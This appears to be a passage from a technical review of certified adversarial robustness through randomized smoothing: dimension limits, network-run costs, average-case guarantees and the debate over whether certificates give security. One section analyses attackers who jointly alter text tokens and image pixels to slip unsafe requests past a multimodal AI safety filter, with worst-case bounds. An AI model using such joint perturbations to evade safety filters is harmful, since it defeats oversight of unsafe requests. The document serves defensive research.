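The second property is a stronger assumption than the "very mild" one Yang and colleagues call it. Two photographs that differ in a single entry, black in one and white in the other, are at a distance of 1 in every norm, but a classifier of photographs does not need to distinguish them. Photographs of a cat and a dog differ in thousands of entries, and the distributions of their noisy versions can remain easy to tell apart under noise that hides any single entry.

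Higher resolution by itself need not make certification harder, which weakens the conclusion of Blum and colleagues that the required noise will eventually dominate the useful information in an image. Doubling a picture's width and height quadruples its entries, so each entry needs twice as much noise. But a network can then average each 2 × 2 block of pixels, which halves the noise again and loses very little if neighbouring pixels have almost the same colour. The obstacle on ImageNet is that the noise for an 8-level attack is too strong at any resolution in use. The ResNet-50 of Cohen and colleagues already falls to 44 per cent clean accuracy at σ = 1.

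### Why ℓ0 and ℓ1 schemes partly escape

The ℓ0 size is not a norm, so Yang and colleagues exclude it from their theorem, and the radius certified by ablation can grow with the image. With 1,000 visible pixels out of 50,176, even a unanimous vote certifies at most 34 altered pixels. In a 448 × 448 version of the same photograph, with 1,000 visible pixels out of 200,704, the limit rises to 138. A thousand scattered pixels show about as much of the scene at either resolution, so the vote should hardly change. However, the radius covers the same share of the image in both cases, about 0.07 per cent, which is far smaller than most stickers.

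In ℓ1, experiments are consistent with a limit that doesn't depend on the number of entries in the image. With uniform noise and stability training, Yang and colleagues certified 39 per cent of ImageNet photographs and 28 per cent of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 4, even though the photographs have 49 times as many entries. But the ℓ1 size of an attack on the same part of a scene grows with resolution. Turning 1 per cent of a picture from black to white is a change of about 31 in ℓ1 on CIFAR-10 and 1,505 on ImageNet.

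With splitting noise, the number of visible entries stays constant as images grow if λ grows in proportion to the number of entries. At λ = 6.06, about 12,400 entries of the photograph are visible in an average run. At 448 × 448, a λ of about 24 would keep the same number visible and make the largest certifiable radius four times as large, but the exact vote would take four times as many runs, about 12,400 instead of 3,091.

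### Attempts to get round the dimension limit

Choosing the noise level separately for each image creates a new problem in high dimensions. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) explains that Gaussian distributions with different variances become easier to tell apart as the number of entries grows. With 150,528 entries, the length of the noise vector varies by only about 0.18 per cent from draw to draw, so a classifier that knows the clean image can easily distinguish σ = 0.50 from σ = 0.505. On CIFAR-10, the length varies by 1.3 per cent, and the same two levels are much harder to separate. Sun and colleagues therefore had to certify that their choice of σ stays constant near each image.

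Another approach is to reduce the number of dimensions before adding noise. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) smooths in a low-dimensional space that omits features that hardly vary in the data but could be exploited by an attacker. Most of an attack that raises and lowers pixel values at random falls outside such a space. A uniform change in brightness probably doesn't, because brightness varies a lot among real photographs. The sum classifier is weakest against this kind of change.

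*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) starts from a bound by Wu and colleagues (2021) that also seems to make the ℓ2 radius fall as 1/√d. The bound is 5/√d times the radius of a ball that contains a given share of the noise. For Gaussian noise with a fixed σ, the ball's radius is about σ√d, so the bound is roughly 5σ at any image size. The bound shrinks with dimension only if the total length of the noise stays fixed.

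The defender can also use more information than the vote. Yang and colleagues mention a method that improves the radius by computing many statistics of the base classifier, but it makes certification take 100 times as long. They note that their theorem concerns two classes, so a certificate that considers many classes together might do better. The theorem does apply to current certificates, which bound the top two classes separately.

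### The number of network runs

Standard certification takes 10,000 to 100,000 runs of the network per image. The exact vote with splitting noise needs more than 510 runs for each unit of ℓ1 radius, or just over 2,000 for a radius of 4, whatever the size of the network. If this is too slow, a defender can estimate the vote from a random sample of the runs. For example, if the top class wins 80 per cent of the runs at λ = 6.06, all 3,091 runs certify a radius of 3.6, while a random 1,000 of them certify about 3.1, with the usual small risk of error.

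Some savings come from better statistics. For example, Delattre and colleagues pool unlikely classes. They start with three groups: the leading class, the runner-up and all other classes. They take a class out of the third group whenever that group has more votes than the runner-up. If this ends with four groups, the lower bound for a class with 45 per cent of 10,000 votes rises from about 42.6 to 43.3 per cent. They warn that splitting the permitted error rate in half can be invalid. The split is valid if the defender chooses the leading class on a separate batch, because the highest count among the rivals is never below the count of the true runner-up. Such methods change only how votes are counted, so they work equally well for replaced, hidden or rounded pixels.

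Delattre and colleagues also derive a larger radius for networks whose output changes at a limited rate. The result depends on that rate, so it gives up smoothing's main advantage of needing no knowledge of the network. Computing the exact rate for a neural network is intractable, and the result applies to Gaussian noise.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* reports the largest speedup, but its guarantee does not cover the real network. It replaces most of the runs with a linear approximation, which makes certification up to 494 times faster on small devices such as a Raspberry Pi. The approximation assumes small noise, so it suits ablation poorly, where a typical draw hides 98 per cent of the pixels.

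### A guarantee for the average image

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, keep the network intact and weaken the promise instead. Their method, ProxC, replaces the vote count with a cheap test:

1. Choose a score, such as the network's highest class probability on a noisy copy, and approve an image if its score is above a threshold.
2. Collect unlabelled images from the same source as the future inputs, and use the ordinary certificate to find out how often the cheap test would approve an image that an attack can flip.
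3. Set the threshold so that, on average over future images, at most 5 per cent are both approved and flipped, even if an attacker alters each one within the radius.

The approval takes one run at test time, but the label still takes a vote over 50 noisy copies. The table shows results on ImageNet for Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 and an ℓ2 radius of 0.14, which allows a change of about 36 levels if only one entry changes.

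| Method | Network runs per image | Images certified (%) | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary smoothing | 2,000 | 70.1 | For each image |
| ProxC alone | 51 | 56.1 | On average |
| ProxC, with smoothing for the images it rejects | 829 | 72.4 | On average |

These shares include images with a wrong label. If only correct labels count, ordinary smoothing certifies 56.1 per cent. In their table, Zargarbashi and colleagues also list the Lipschitz network of Hu and colleagues, which certifies 35.0 per cent in a single run, with a guarantee for each image.

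An average guarantee is much weaker against an attacker who can choose the starting image, because it covers any alteration of a typical image but not an image picked for its vulnerability. Five per cent of all images is up to 9 per cent of those that ProxC approves by itself, and these could be concentrated in one class.

ProxC needs only a formula for how far an attack can raise a probability under the chosen noise, so in principle it also covers discrete schemes. But the formulas for discrete noise suit it badly. The rate of mistaken approvals must start low enough that no attack can raise it above 5 per cent. Under Gaussian noise, an attack of size 0.14 can raise a rate of 2.7 per cent to 5 per cent, so some mistakes are allowed. With ablation and 1,000 visible pixels, altering three pixels can add 5.9 points to any rate, even zero. ProxC can therefore guarantee against at most two altered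 pixels, compared with 34 for a full vote. For splitting noise, the ℓ1 radius must stay below 0.1λ, a tenth of what an exact vote can reach.

### Recognizing what the noise leaves

Even with unlimited runs, a certificate needs a base classifier that can recognize the randomized image. Diffusion denoisers removed most of the need to retrain classifiers for Gaussian noise, because they learn to undo the same noise that the theorem requires. A defender could also put a network that restores the image in front of the classifier for discrete noise, without affecting the guarantee.

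The closest match for random replacement is a discrete diffusion model, which learns to restore values that a random process has replaced. The closest match for hidden pixels is the masked autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct a picture from part of it. Masked autoencoders usually hide about three quarters of a picture's tiles at random. Column ablation with 19-pixel columns hides about 86 per cent of them and leaves the rest in one strip, which makes the task harder but keeps it the same kind. Scattered ablation is a different kind of task, because nearly every tile keeps a few true pixels and loses the others. A model trained on whole tiles has had no practice with such input, and certified accuracy would depend on how well it could learn to restore a photograph from 2 per cent of its pixels.

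Lee and colleagues, Levine and Feizi, and Salman and colleagues all trained their networks on the same kind of randomized images that they later used for certification. Dropping the tokens of hidden tiles saved computation but didn't remove the need for this training. Saxena and colleagues had to train on masked traffic signs even with PatchCleanser, which hides only a small part of the image at a time.

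### Certifying images and text together

Retraining is least practical for large models that take both pictures and text. A safety filter for such a model labels each request safe or unsafe, and a request may be unsafe only because it combines a picture and a sentence that are each harmless alone. Text consists of discrete tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an attacker replaces whole tokens. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore randomizes the tokens with a discrete scheme, adds Gaussian noise to the pixels, and certifies robustness to changes in both at once.

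Certifying the text and the image separately doesn't protect against an attacker who changes both. Suppose the text scheme hides each token with probability 0.8, the pixels receive noise with σ = 0.5, and the filter flags a request as unsafe in 90 per cent of draws. The table gives the lowest share of draws flagged as unsafe that the attacker can reach by altering one token, the image, or both.

| Attack | ℓ2 change to the picture 0.3 | ℓ2 change to the picture 0.5 |
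|---|---|---|
| One token only | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Picture only | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Both, bounded one after the other | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| Both, bounded jointly | 0.57 | 0.45 |

With a change of 0.5, each attack alone leaves a majority, but the two together may not leave one. With a change of 0.3, a defender could apply the text bound and then apply the Gaussian bound to the result. This gives a valid but overly pessimistic bound of 0.47, while the true worst case is 0.57.

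The joint bound again uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma. The likelihood ratio of a randomized request is the ratio for its tokens times the ratio for its pixels, and the worst-case classifier ranks requests by this product. With tokens alone, many outcomes share the same ratio, so the proof may have to randomize among tied outcomes. The Gaussian noise on the pixels makes the ratio continuous, so a single threshold always gives the exact bound. The defender finds that threshold numerically and repeats the calculation for the worst permitted change to the text.

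Delattre, Wu and colleagues tested the method on image and text pairs from the Hateful Memes data set that are safe separately but unsafe together. For comparison, they hid random parts of the image and the text independently, as an earlier multimodal certificate did. At every share of visible parts, the filter's unsafe score fell below the threshold, and the comparison method certified no examples. The pairs were a hard test for hiding because losing either half removes the evidence that the pair is unsafe.

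They also lower the threshold for flagging a request far below one half. If the filter gives an unsafe score of 0.6 under noise with σ = 0.5, a threshold of 0.5 certifies an ℓ2 radius of 0.13 for the picture, while a threshold of 0.1 certifies 0.77. At the lower threshold, the filter flags any request that looks unsafe in more than a tenth of draws. This makes it harder to evade but more likely to block harmless requests.

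### Does a certificate make a system secure?

Cullen and colleagues argue that larger and faster certificates would still not make models secure. They object that an adversarial example can itself be certified, and conclude that only a missing certificate gives the operator reliable information. They worry that the word "guaranteed" will persuade operators to drop other protections. A certificate for one ℓp norm also gives little assurance against other kinds of attack, such as rotating a picture. Because certificates can help attackers too, Cullen and colleagues recommend showing them only to people with trusted access to the model.

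The usual defence of certificates is that they work if the attacker can change the input only by a limited amount. Zargarbashi and colleagues describe the standard procedure, in which the operator certifies every input as it arrives, uses the label if the radius is large enough, and otherwise abstains. If the classifier labels the clean picture correctly, an altered picture with a wrong label and a certified radius of 0.5 must lie more than 0.5 away from the clean one, so an attacker who can't move that far can't produce it. For text, if the attacker may insert tokens, the certificate must cover deletions, because those lead back to the original.

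Cullen and colleagues accept that the label stays constant against a limited attacker, so the disagreement is about whether real attackers have such limits. For pixel changes, the critics have the stronger case. An ℓ2 radius of 3, which the best ImageNet systems certify for fewer than a third of pictures, is equivalent to changing every entry in the image by about two brightness levels. An attacker can make changes four times as large and still leave a picture that looks normal to a person. A patch attacker more plausibly has a limit, because a sticker that covers half of a road sign attracts attention.
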